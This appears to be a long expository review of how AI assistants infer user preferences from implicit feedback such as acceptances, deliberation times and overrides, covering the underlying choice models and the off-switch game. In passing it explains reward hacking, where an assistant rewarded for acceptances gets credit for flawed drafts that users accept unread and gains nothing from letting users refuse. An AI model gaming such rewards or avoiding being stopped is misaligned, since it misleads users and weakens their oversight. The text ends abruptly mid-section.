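# Learning What Users Want from Their Behaviour: Implicit Feedback in AI Assistants, Manipulation, and Showing Users Their Revealed Preferences

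## Implicit feedback and the proposal to show people what it reveals

Implicit feedback is information about what a user wants, taken from ordinary behaviour rather than from a rating or an answer to a question. Search engines and recommendation services have long learned from it, and developers of AI assistants now use it to decide when to offer help and how to train the underlying models. For example, suppose a project manager's director asks her for a long quarterly summary, and her email assistant offers a draft. She looks at it for eight seconds, clicks to accept, and then rewrites half of it before sending.

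The log now holds an acceptance, a delay and an edit, but their meaning is much less certain. She may want drafts for reports of this kind but dislike the assistant's style, or she may have clicked only because editing is easier than starting from an empty window. She may have spent the eight seconds doubting the draft or reading its four paragraphs, or a colleague may have interrupted her. A developer who counts acceptances will record a success, while one who compares the draft with the email she sent will record something closer to a partial failure.

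### The basic terms

If the manager had pressed a thumbs-up button, she would have given explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, a page of design guidance, lists the usual forms, including thumbs, five-star scales and short questionnaires. All the feedback in her log is implicit. Her rewriting is an override, the term for any act of rejecting, undoing, correcting or interrupting what the system did or proposed. The eight seconds are her response time, which includes the time she spent deciding, called the deliberation time, but also time spent on other things.

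Researchers disagree about which feedback is implicit. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) counts people's edits as implicit feedback, whereas *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts them among the most explicit signals a user can give. Follow-up messages in chat are also hard to classify. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats a follow-up such as a request to label the axis of a plot as implicit feedback, because it implies that the first answer fell short. Edits and follow-up requests are both implicit on the definition above, because the person is trying to get a good email or plot, and any lesson for the system is a by-product.

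If someone asks the manager when she wants help, she may answer that she wants it when a deadline is close. That is her stated preference. Suppose that over a month she accepts drafts for long emails and dismisses them for short ones, whatever the deadline. Her revealed preference, inferred from her choices, is for help with long emails. The software may store or compute a description of her preferences, called an inferred profile, and act on it, for instance by offering drafts only when the reply will be long. *Modeling and Optimizing User Preferences in AI Copilots* (Afzoon, Jahanandish and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such assistants, sorts the techniques by whether they work before, during or after an interaction. For the manager, they might use her settings and old emails before the interaction, her pause and click during it, and her edits afterwards.

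Developers can also use behaviour to train the assistant. A developer might give each draft a reward of one if the user accepts it and zero if she dismisses it. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to a system's action and trains the system to increase. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of draft that earned high rewards and less likely to produce others. Asking a person about every draft would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Direct preference optimization leaves out the separate reward model and trains the assistant on pairs of outputs, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

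Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If acceptance is the reward, the summary the manager half rewrote gets the full reward. A draft with a fluent opening and wrong figures in its fourth paragraph would too, if she clicked accept before reading that far.

### From clicks to drafts

The idea is older than language models. Oard and Kim (1998), in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, observed that people avoid rating things because it takes effort. They proposed inferring something like a rating from what people do anyway, and grouped the useful behaviour into examining an item (opening it, reading it for a long time), retaining it (saving, printing, deleting) and referring to it (replying, forwarding, quoting). Several of their examples come from email. Filing a message in its own new folder is better evidence of value than leaving it in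 the usual one. If a mail program keeps everything by default, deleting a message suggests that the user valued it less than those she kept.

Oard and Kim also described two ways to use such records. A system can estimate the rating a user would have given and use it to predict future ratings. Or it can predict behaviour, such as how long she will read the next article, and infer from that how much she will value it. They pointed to a 1993 news filter that selected articles with long predicted reading times, which assumes that users always value an article more the longer they read it. A developer who rewards an assistant for acceptances makes much the same assumption about acceptances.

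Four years later, Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, worked out what can be inferred from a click on a search result. His example is a user who receives ten links and clicks on the ones ranked 1, 3 and 7. If she reads from top to bottom, she has passed over link 2 to reach link 3, so link 3 probably suits her better than link 2, and link 7 probably suits her better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Clicks therefore show relative preferences among the links a person has seen, not whether those links are good. They also don't show whether a page at rank 10,000 would have been better, because nobody scrolls that far. Joachims supported this with records from an earlier search engine, using about 1,400 queries per comparison. Three ranking methods of clearly different quality produced almost the same average click position, because people pick the most promising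 of the links they are shown.

Likewise, the manager's click can show that she preferred the draft to the alternatives on her screen, perhaps only a blank window, but not that the draft was good.

Clicks were easy to record. In the system Joachims used, each link led first to an intermediate server, which logged the click and sent the user on to the page she wanted. He wrote that this could be "transparent to the user", meaning that she would not notice it, whereas later writing on AI design uses "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense.

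Suggestion tools brought the practice closer to people's own writing. In 2016, Google's engineers described Smart Reply, which proposes short answers to emails, and in 2019 they described Smart Compose, which completes sentences as the user types. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) cite both as prominent examples in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, and criticise published accounts of email assistants for rarely including a tested policy for when to offer help.

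Developers want implicit feedback mainly because users give so little explicit feedback. Chang and colleagues report that 1 to 3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They took this figure from Wang and colleagues, who cite a guide that Tuomas Lounamaa posted on the website of the company Nebuly in May 2024, so it is best read as a rough industry number. Wang and colleagues add that users who do rate tend to hold strong positive or negative opinions, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent requests for ratings made users less satisfied.

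Signals in ordinary conversation are more plentiful. In a collection of 88,920 chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues used, about 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and about 5% contained signs of satisfaction. The AI model GPT-4 labelled the conversations, so its errors affect these shares. Shares of conversations also aren't directly comparable with a share of users, but the gap is wide enough to explain the interest in implicit feedback.

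Search engines have learned successfully from users' clicks, but people seldom click on links in chat. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded paid participants' mouse movements and, through webcams, their eye movements, with their consent. When they added this data to the text, their reward model picked the response the user preferred in 64% of side-by-side comparisons, compared with 55% using text alone and about 50% for guessing. They warned that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse movements, or even their eye movements, without asking.

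### The proposal and its four claims

In a study by Lai and colleagues, fifty people chose between written email scenarios. They said afterwards that urgency had mattered most to them, but their choices followed how much effort the email took to write. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend that systems learn from implicit feedback: which suggestions people accept, how long they deliberate, and how often they override the system. A settings page that asks people when they want help assumes they understand their own motives, which they may not.

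They warn that "implicit learning without transparency risks manipulating user trust" and propose showing users their revealed preferences. They expect this to make the system accountable for its decisions and to help users understand when they really need assistance. People uneasy with AI might benefit most, since their stated reasons differed most from their choices in the study. An appendix includes a sample dashboard with the line "Your AI requests: 78% high-effort emails, 12% urgent emails".

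The proposal is a short design recommendation that Lai and colleagues did not test. Their participants never worked with an assistant, so they had no drafts to accept or override, and they never saw a dashboard. Lai and colleagues leave open whether showing people the gap would change their later preferences.

The recommendation also combines four independent claims. One is that behaviour is informative, so the manager's clicks, pauses and edits are worth acting on. This could be true even if there were no danger.

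The claim that hidden learning is dangerous needs its own support, and the phrase about manipulating trust is vague about the danger. The assistant might steer the user towards wants that are easier to satisfy, or she might come to rely on it more than the quality of its drafts justifies. The phrase also implies that the problem is secrecy. If the problem is that the assistant is rewarded when she accepts its drafts, telling her would not change that reward.

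Lai and colleagues do not spell out how disclosure would protect her. Presumably she sees the 78%, realises that she leans on the assistant for her hardest emails, and decides whether she is happy with that. For this to work, she would have to look at the number, understand it and be able to act on it. The number could also reflect what the assistant offers rather than what she wants. If the assistant mostly offers drafts for high-effort emails, most of the drafts she accepts will be for high-effort emails. Joachims met the same problem with rankings, where the recorded choices depend on what the system displayed.

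Accountability requires more than showing users what the system has inferred. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) makes the usual argument that transparency promotes accountability because users can audit decisions and challenge them. The sample dashboard would give the manager something to audit but no way to challenge it, such as a button to correct the profile or a person who must answer her complaint. Microsoft's guidelines include both "Learn from user behavior" and "Notify users about changes", but a notice that something has changed is even weaker than a display of what the system has inferred.

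### One person's profile and everybody's model

In the proposal, "learn" can mean two different things. The system could build a profile of the manager and use it to serve her, or a developer could pool the behaviour of many users to train a single model that serves them all.

Wang and colleagues describe work from 2024 by Ge Gao and others that comes close to the personal arrangement. A writing assistant inferred preferences from people's edits, and a separate component used them to guide later drafts without changing the underlying language model. Because this kind of design keeps the inferred preferences separate from the model, a developer could at least try to show them to the user to read and correct.

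Wang and colleagues' proposed method belongs to the shared arrangement. They collect conversations in which a user showed dissatisfaction and mark the disappointing reply as rejected. The current model is then given the user's complaint and instructed to write an improved reply, which is marked as preferred. Training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred one than the rejected one, and the cycle repeats. The smaller of two models improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. The users' behaviour showed which replies had failed, but they never saw the new ones, so what counted as a better reply depended on the model. Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results when they trained on the content of such complaints, which suggests that the signal is noisy even when there is plenty of it.

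Lai and colleagues recommend an assistant that starts with one fixed rule for everybody and learns about individual users later, once each has produced enough data. The rule's weights are derived from the choices of their fifty participants: 55% for effort, 22.5% each for the sender's importance and the type of email, and nothing for urgency. On the manager's first day, the assistant would therefore act on the participants' revealed preferences instead of her own.

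The distinction matters for each part of the proposal. A mistake in her profile spoils her own drafts, and she has some chance of spotting it, whereas a mistake in a shared model affects people who never gave the signal behind it, and one manager's overrides count for very little among those of thousands. One product might also do both, keeping a profile of her and using her edits in the next version of the shared model. A dashboard that reports 78% high-effort emails describes her own use of the assistant, and it could be accurate without showing her what the shared model had learned from everyone else.

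## What acceptance and deliberation time say in theory about a preference

The project manager's click shows that she preferred a draft to no draft, but not how strongly, and an assistant often needs to know that. If it can write either a plain reply that is always adequate or a bolder one that is usually better but occasionally embarrassing, the right choice depends on how much better and how embarrassing the bolder one could be. Statisticians and psychologists have worked out what choices and decision times can reveal about the strength of a preference, and what has to be true of people for the inference to work.

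### Choices alone

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score and assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people choose the higher one. If the scores of options A and B are s_A and s_B, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

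Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.982 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. The gap is the preference strength, and a developer can use the formula to calculate it from how often people choose A. If they choose A 88% of the time, the gap is about 2.

This works well when the acceptance rate is moderate and badly when it is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the manager accepts all 50 drafts of long reports. She had about a 40% chance of doing so with a gap of 4 and about an 88% chance with a gap of 6, so the record hardly helps to tell the two apart. Taken literally, an acceptance rate of 1 implies an infinite gap. In 2007, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, working on a related model, replaced a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of choices. The estimate then depends on how often the system asked. Accepting 20 out of 20 implies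 a gap of 3.7, and accepting 200 out of 200 implies a gap of 6.0.

Small errors about near-certain choices can also spread to other predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example that works as follows. People choose reply A over reply C 99% of the time, and reply B over reply C 98% of the time. Nobody has compared A with B, so the model has to work out which of two very strong preferences is the stronger. Two models trained on the same data learn probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first pair, each about one percentage point off. The second model then predicts that A against B is a coin toss, at 0.50, while the first gives A a probability of 0.96. (Their formula actually comes to 0.995, which makes the problem slightly worse.)

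### The drift-diffusion model

The acceptance rate for an assistant's suggestions will often be near one end of the range, because people accept some kinds of suggestion almost always and others almost never. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in an online shop. Most shoppers skip most products, so a skip gives little information about how much a shopper dislikes a particular item. But shoppers who strongly want to skip tend to do it quickly, and those who are tempted take longer, so response time might help show how strong the preference is.

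To turn this into numbers they use a simple version of the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to work by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978. In this model the manager first spends some time taking in the options, which psychologists call non-decision time. Then she starts weighing them, and the model represents this as a running total of evidence that begins at zero. The total drifts at an average rate u, the difference in utility between accepting and dismissing, where utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. Random noise pushes it up and down on the way. After a time τ the total is

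E(τ) = uτ + B(τ)

where B(τ) is Brownian motion, a random wandering whose variance grows by one unit per unit of time. When the total reaches an upper barrier, a, she accepts. If it reaches −a first, she dismisses the draft. The moment it arrives is her deliberation time, t. The barrier stands for caution: someone with a high barrier wants a lot of evidence before acting, and someone with a low one clicks on the first hint.

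If an acceptance counts as +1 and a dismissal as −1, the averages over many such decisions are

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

E[choice] = tanh(au)

E[t] = (a/u) tanh(au), or a² when u = 0

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Dividing the second line by the third makes it cancel, which leaves

E[choice] / E[t] = u/a

A strong preference therefore shows up as consistent choices made quickly.

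The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2au. Choices alone give only the product of caution (a) and preference (u), so they cannot distinguish a cautious person with a mild preference from a hasty person with a strong one. Choices and times together also give the quotient, u/a, so one can solve for u and a separately. Khai Xiang Chiong and colleagues used this relation to build an estimator for mobile advertisements. Li and colleagues found that it performed well less consistently than the plain ratio.

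The table gives the model's averages for a careful user and a careless one.

| User | Utility difference (u) | Probability of accepting | Mean deliberation time | u/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (a = 1) | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful (a = 1) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Careful (a = 1) | 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Careful (a = 1) | 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Careless (a = 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0 |
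| Careless (a = 0.5) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.23 | 2 |

When the careful user's preference grows from 2 to 3, her acceptance rate barely changes, from 0.982 to 0.998, but her mean deliberation time drops by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 335 choices at each preference level to make the difference in acceptance rates twice as large as its standard error, but only about 25 to do the same for the difference in times.

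### Why one quick click proves little

The careless user with no preference takes an average time of 0.25 to decide, less than the careful user with a strong preference. A system that treated faster decisions as a sign of stronger preference would rank the strength of these two users' preferences in the wrong order.

People differ in caution more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues fitted the model to 42 people choosing between food gambles, in which each option gave an equal chance of two foods, and found barriers from 0.715 to 2.467. By the a² formula, the least cautious person would take half a second on average to choose when indifferent between the options, and the most cautious about six seconds. For the most cautious person to average half a second, the utility difference would have to be about 4.8, well beyond any in the table.

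A careless user's inconsistent choices show that she has no preference. She accepts half the time, so her average choice is zero and so is the ratio, however fast she clicks. Seeing this requires repeated choices, because a single quick acceptance looks the same whether it came from eagerness or chance. Individual deliberation times also vary widely. For the careful user with u = 2, the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.32 for a single deliberation time, two-thirds of the mean.

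Comparing each person only with herself solves part of the remaining problem. The ratio measures u/a, not u, but dividing all of the manager's preferences by the same barrier a leaves their order unchanged. Comparisons between people can still mislead because their barriers may differ. In the last row of the table, the careless user with u = 1 has the same ratio as the careful user with u = 2. Comparisons within one person can also mislead if her caution changes. If she clicks faster on everything when a deadline is close, the system could mistake her haste for a liking for whatever it offered that afternoon.

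Measured response time also includes non-decision time. In the food experiment this ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds across participants, and Li and colleagues treated it as constant for each person. For the manager, reading may account for most of it, and it will vary with the length of each draft. People may also read for longer when they like what they see. Chang and colleagues found that their participants spent more time on the response they preferred, and the 1993 news filter that Oard and Kim described relied on the same tendency. The log records only the total of reading and deliberation time, so a long time could be evidence in favour of a draft, if the manager spent it reading, or evidence against a strong preference for it, if they spent it deliberating.

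### Estimating strength from choices and times

Li and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use response times in interactive learning where a system repeatedly chooses which pair of options to show next. For each pair, their method divides the average choice by the average deliberation time. It then fits a linear regression across all pairs, so what it learns about some options carries over to others with similar features. Older ways of fitting the drift-diffusion model were too slow to run while a user waits, and the faster ones handled each pair separately.

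Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and response times. They fitted the model to each person's records in three existing datasets of food choices, from 42, 31 and 39 people, and then generated new choices and times from the fitted model. Given a fixed amount of time to find the item each simulated person liked best, the method made fewer mistakes than methods that used choices alone. Using the whole response time in place of the deliberation time made little difference. Every simulated person behaved exactly as the theory requires, so these results show that the method would work on people who do the same. In a separate test on artificial data, times helped most where preferences were strong, and they added little but did no harm where preferences were weak.

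Two studies of human response times give some reason to think people are roughly like that. John Clithero, who collected the data from the 31 people, reported in 2018 that the drift-diffusion model predicted their choices better than a standard model that ignores time. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) found that response times also improved predictions in an experiment where people chose between a reward now and one later. Both studies concern small, simple choices, and neither involved reading a page of text.

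An email assistant has a further problem, which is that it rarely shows anyone the same draft twice. It can't average over repeats, so it needs a second model to predict the mean deliberation time for each new draft, and that prediction will be wrong to some extent. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective that tolerates such errors. The obvious objective is to choose the strength r that minimises

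(Y − r·t)²

where Y is the choice and t the predicted mean time. Any error in t then goes straight into r. Their version is

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where T is the time the user actually took and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength, made from choices alone. If t is too low, T − t will on average be too high by the same amount, and the middle term makes up most of the difference. What remains is proportional to the product of the two errors. If t and r₀ are each off by a tenth, r is off by something like a hundredth.

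Sawarni and colleagues also proved how much deliberation times improve estimates when rewards are a linear function of an option's features. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when times are used too. This generalizes the earlier problem of the perfect record. All of their tests used simulated times. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of around 500,000 images generated from text prompts, but it replaced the human judges with an existing scoring model and generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion formulas. Their main analysis also assumes that everyone has the same reward function and the same barrier, so it doesn't cover the careless user.

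*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without comparing one person's times with another's. It sorts the comparisons into groups in which speed should mean the same thing, most simply one group per person, and uses only the order of the times within each group. Suppose the manager picked one draft over another in 1.2 seconds, made a second choice in 1.7 seconds and a third in 2.3. The training objective then favours scores in which the first pair has the widest gap and the third the narrowest. Each ranking ends with an artificial entry whose gap is zero, which pushes the model to score the chosen draft above the rejected one in every pair. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. The method assumes only that quicker choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it needs no formula linking seconds to strength.

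In simulations that gave each group its own speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It needed the least data when the simulated times were clean and the most when they came from a drift-diffusion model, which produced the noisiest times. Another method, which converted times directly into strengths and ignored differences in speed between groups, did worse than using no times.

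Kaufmann and colleagues found that human response times were not a useful signal in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers written by language models. They suspect the annotation task was the cause, because workers also spent time rating the strength of their preference, sorting it into categories and justifying it. When the researchers replaced response time with agreement among the four people who judged each pair, the reward model gained 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. So the ranking method can work on real data if the signal is good. Of these tests, the one on MultiPref response times is the closest to the manager's situation, because people were reading text and doing other things while being timed.

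Users whose feedback is pooled differ in what they want as well as in how fast they choose. Suppose three in four managers slightly prefer short summaries, with a utility difference of u = 0.5, and the fourth strongly prefers long ones, with u = −3. If everyone has a barrier of 1, about 55% of all choices go to short summaries, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives short summaries the higher score. But the average utility difference is −0.375, which favours long ones. Even if the fourth manager chooses long summaries every time, her choices can't show that she cares six times as much as the others, however many choices the developer collects.

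How quickly she chooses can show it, if the model is right. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, multiply each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took, with quick choices counting for more. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the average of these products equal the population's average preference. The formula uses the barrier, which they estimate from the distribution of response times. It works without data on who made which choice, and one choice per person is enough. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related result for models that adapt to a new kind of user from a few examples in the prompt. With choices alone, no such model can adapt correctly to every possible user, and adding response times removes this limitation. The result assumes that each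 kind of user is represented by several annotators with identical preferences.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on people's deliberation times as well as simulated ones. They used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. To set a target, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from all of that person's choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover the target's direction from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, their method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while Bradley–Terry levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. That is an error of under four degrees rather than roughly six and a half. This is evidence that people's deliberation times contain usable information, but the gain is small, the preferences had only two dimensions, and the target itself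 came from fitting Bradley–Terry to the choices.

The method also depends on everyone having the same barrier. If barriers differ, hasty people will tend to count for more than careful people who want the same things just as much. Averaging utilities also only makes sense if one person's unit of utility can be compared with another's, and here the assumption of equal caution makes them comparable. Echenique and colleagues explicitly aim for this utilitarian average. A developer who thinks that three people's mild preference should outweigh one person's strong one would have no reason to use the correction.

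They urge developers to start recording response times, since the times cost almost nothing to collect and require no tracking of individuals. Li and colleagues are more cautious. They list privacy, manipulation and bias against people who respond slowly among the risks, and say that businesses should always get users' consent before recording response times. A user who pauses to think before clicking accept may not know that the pause is being recorded.

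### When a suggestion goes unaccepted

So far the user has always chosen between two options, but much of the feedback in an assistant's log is more one-sided. If the manager copies a paragraph from a reply, she presumably found it useful. If she doesn't, she may have disliked it, read it and learned what she needed, or never looked at it. In programming editors, a suggestion disappears as soon as the developer presses another key. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) cites studies from 2024 in which acceptance rose as suggestions arrived faster, so some of the unaccepted suggestions had come too late.

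*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two difficulties. First, the data contain no definite negatives. Copied replies are positive examples, and all the others are unlabelled. A reward model trained to treat the unlabelled replies as failures would learn that many good replies are bad. Second, the data have selection bias, because some kinds of reply are more likely to get feedback than others. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained on copying might therefore learn to score the kinds of reply that people copy above the kinds that they like.

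ImplicitRM assumes that a user copies a reply only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would act on liking it. These two conditions divide users into four groups, and only those who meet both conditions copy the reply. The other three groups are users who like the reply but wouldn't act on it, users who dislike it but would have acted if they had liked it, and users who dislike it and wouldn't have acted either way. These three look identical in the log because none of them copies the reply. ImplicitRM estimates how likely each uncopied reply is to belong to each of the three.

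Suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance that a user likes its reply. If the user doesn't copy the reply, the assistant should lower that estimate much less in a casual chat, where perhaps 30% of users who like a reply would copy it, than for a factual answer, where 90% would.

| Group an uncopied reply may belong to | Casual chat | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, but user wouldn't act | 51% | 13% |
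| Disliked, user would have acted | 15% | 78% |
| Disliked, and user wouldn't act | 34% | 9% |

If the user didn't copy the reply in the casual chat, it is still slightly more likely than not to have pleased them, whereas the factual answer has probably failed if they didn't copy it.

In training, one small network estimates how likely a user is to like a reply, and another estimates how likely she would be to act. The system calculates the group probabilities from both estimates, uses them as partial labels (the chat reply counts as 51% liked), updates the two networks and repeats. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, this gives an unbiased objective, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer who knew every user's true opinion would use.

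That condition is hard to meet, because the log shows only how often people copy a reply, which is the chance that they like it multiplied by the chance that those who like it copy it. A copy rate of 18% could mean that 60% like the reply and 30% of those copy it, or that 30% like it and 60% of those copy it. In the drift-diffusion model, choices also gave only a product, of caution and preference, but response times supplied a second equation. There is no second equation here. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, notes that when nobody knows what determines which positive examples get a label, learning requires additional assumptions. One of its examples is an advertisement next to search results, where a click depends partly on the advertisement's position on the page.

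The ImplicitRM paper tests its method on three public datasets of replies that people or models had already rated, with most of the ratings hidden. It assigns each reply a probability of prompting feedback, and the reward model gets a positive signal only if the reply is good and does prompt feedback. The paper measures success by R², roughly the share of the variation in the true ratings that the model's scores account for.

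| Dataset | Unlabelled replies treated as bad | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as rejection, a mistake several older methods also avoid. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers made ImplicitRM assume that users liked none of the replies they didn't copy, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning which replies tend to get feedback. The correction mattered more when feedback was rarer. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users acted on a tenth of the good replies, and about 0.10 when they acted on nine-tenths. Real products are probably closer to a tenth.

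The reward model also produced somewhat safer assistants. On HarmBench, a test of whether models avoid harmful output, a version of the language model Qwen2.5 scored 0.926 after training with it, compared with 0.838 after training with the simplest reward model and 0.906 with the best competing reward model tested.

The clicks were all simulated, under ImplicitRM's assumption that nobody ever copies a reply they dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues leave misclicks and other false positives to later work, but false positives may be common for an assistant that learns from acceptances. Because the manager accepted the summary she half rewrote, ImplicitRM would assign a 100% probability that she was satisfied, and it has no way to take her edits into account.

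## What an override reveals, in models and in records of real ones

When the project manager rewrote half of her summary, she overrode the assistant. The simplest interpretation is that people override a system when their own action is worth more to them than the system's. On this reading, her version was better than the draft by enough to justify the effort of writing it.

### Overrides as noisy choices

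Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this idea in a general form, with robots in mind. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of possible acts, and assume that she tends to choose the better ones but sometimes slips:

P(act) ∝ exp(b × value of the act)

The value is how good the result would be for her, and b is how reliably she picks the better option. If b is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always does what is best for her. When she has only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap of b times the difference in value. The system starts with several guesses about what she wants and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those under which her choice was more likely.

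To apply this to an override, a developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what would have followed. Jeon and colleagues use the example of someone switching off a robot. She could have done nothing, and the robot would have continued along its planned path. By switching it off, she chose to keep it where it is. The system can infer that she prefers stopping there to the rest of the plan, and give lower ratings to other plans that share the rejected plan's features.

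The developer has to guess which options the user had, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. Suppose the manager dismisses a draft. If she could only send it or dismiss it, she may have disliked just one sentence. If she could also have edited it, she probably found little in it worth saving. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice". A developer who forgets that the phone version has no edit button will read too much into dismissals made on a phone.

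### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system that aims to benefit a person should let her stop it. In their model, the system can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and wait so that she can stop it.

Suppose an assistant is about to send an email for the manager. Sending it has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −3, so sending it at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. Not sending it is worth 0. If the assistant waits for her decision, and she stops the email only when it is bad, the average is 0.8. Waiting is better because her decision depends on something the assistant doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the system also thinks the action could be either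 good or bad for her.

The benefit shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain of what she wants, and it can disappear if she makes mistakes. If she stopped one email in ten at random, waiting would be worth only 0.18, and the assistant should send the email at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

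The argument also assumes that the system's goal is to benefit the person. An assistant rewarded for acceptances gains nothing by giving the manager a chance to refuse.

### How much one override should change

What a system can learn from an override depends on how well the user spots bad actions. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, 100 of them bad by the manager's standards, and she mistakenly overrides 5% of the good ones. If she catches 90% of the bad ones, she makes 90 justified overrides and 45 mistaken ones, so an overridden action has a 67% chance of being bad. The table compares her with a user who catches only 30%.

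| Share of bad actions caught | Chance an action was bad, if overridden | Chance it was bad, if not overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |

An override from the less attentive user is still some evidence that the action was bad, since the starting figure was 10%. It would be as strong as evidence from the attentive user if she made fewer mistaken overrides, about one for every 60 good actions. But the absence of an override would still be very weak evidence that an action was good, because she fails to override 70 of the 100 bad ones. This weakness matters more in practice, since in most logs the actions that nobody overrode far outnumber the rest.

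More data may not help, because the log can be identical whether a user sometimes notices problems or has stopped reading the prompts. Suppose ten similar actions, either all good or all bad, go through without an override. If the less attentive user had an independent 30% chance of noticing a problem each time, the probability that the actions are bad falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If she has stopped reading prompts of that kind, it should stay at 10%.

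### When people step in

On the simple reading, people intervene when the system's current action is poor. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people experienced in operating robots remotely. They supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and could take control at any moment. The 24 sessions produced about 200,000 recorded steps. *Q-OIL* also trained a reference model for each task to estimate how close the arm was to finishing and how good each possible action was.

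By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times, but people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. On data set aside for testing, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. Both rules raised many false alarms, as only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the progress rule and 11% of those flagged by the action rule were real interventions. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the instruction would partly explain the finding.

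Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and about 30% of the stretches under human control left the arm further from finishing the task. The reference model may have undervalued some sensible approaches, such as grasping an object from the other side, but a system that copied every correction would still often copy a worse action. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections to suggest what the robot should try next, and use success at the task to determine what it keeps.

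*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used a larger dataset, with 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. Its 120 participants watched a real robot arm put shapes into colour-matched holes and could push it off course whenever they liked. They believed the robot was learning from them, but its paths were planned in advance and some were deliberately wrong.

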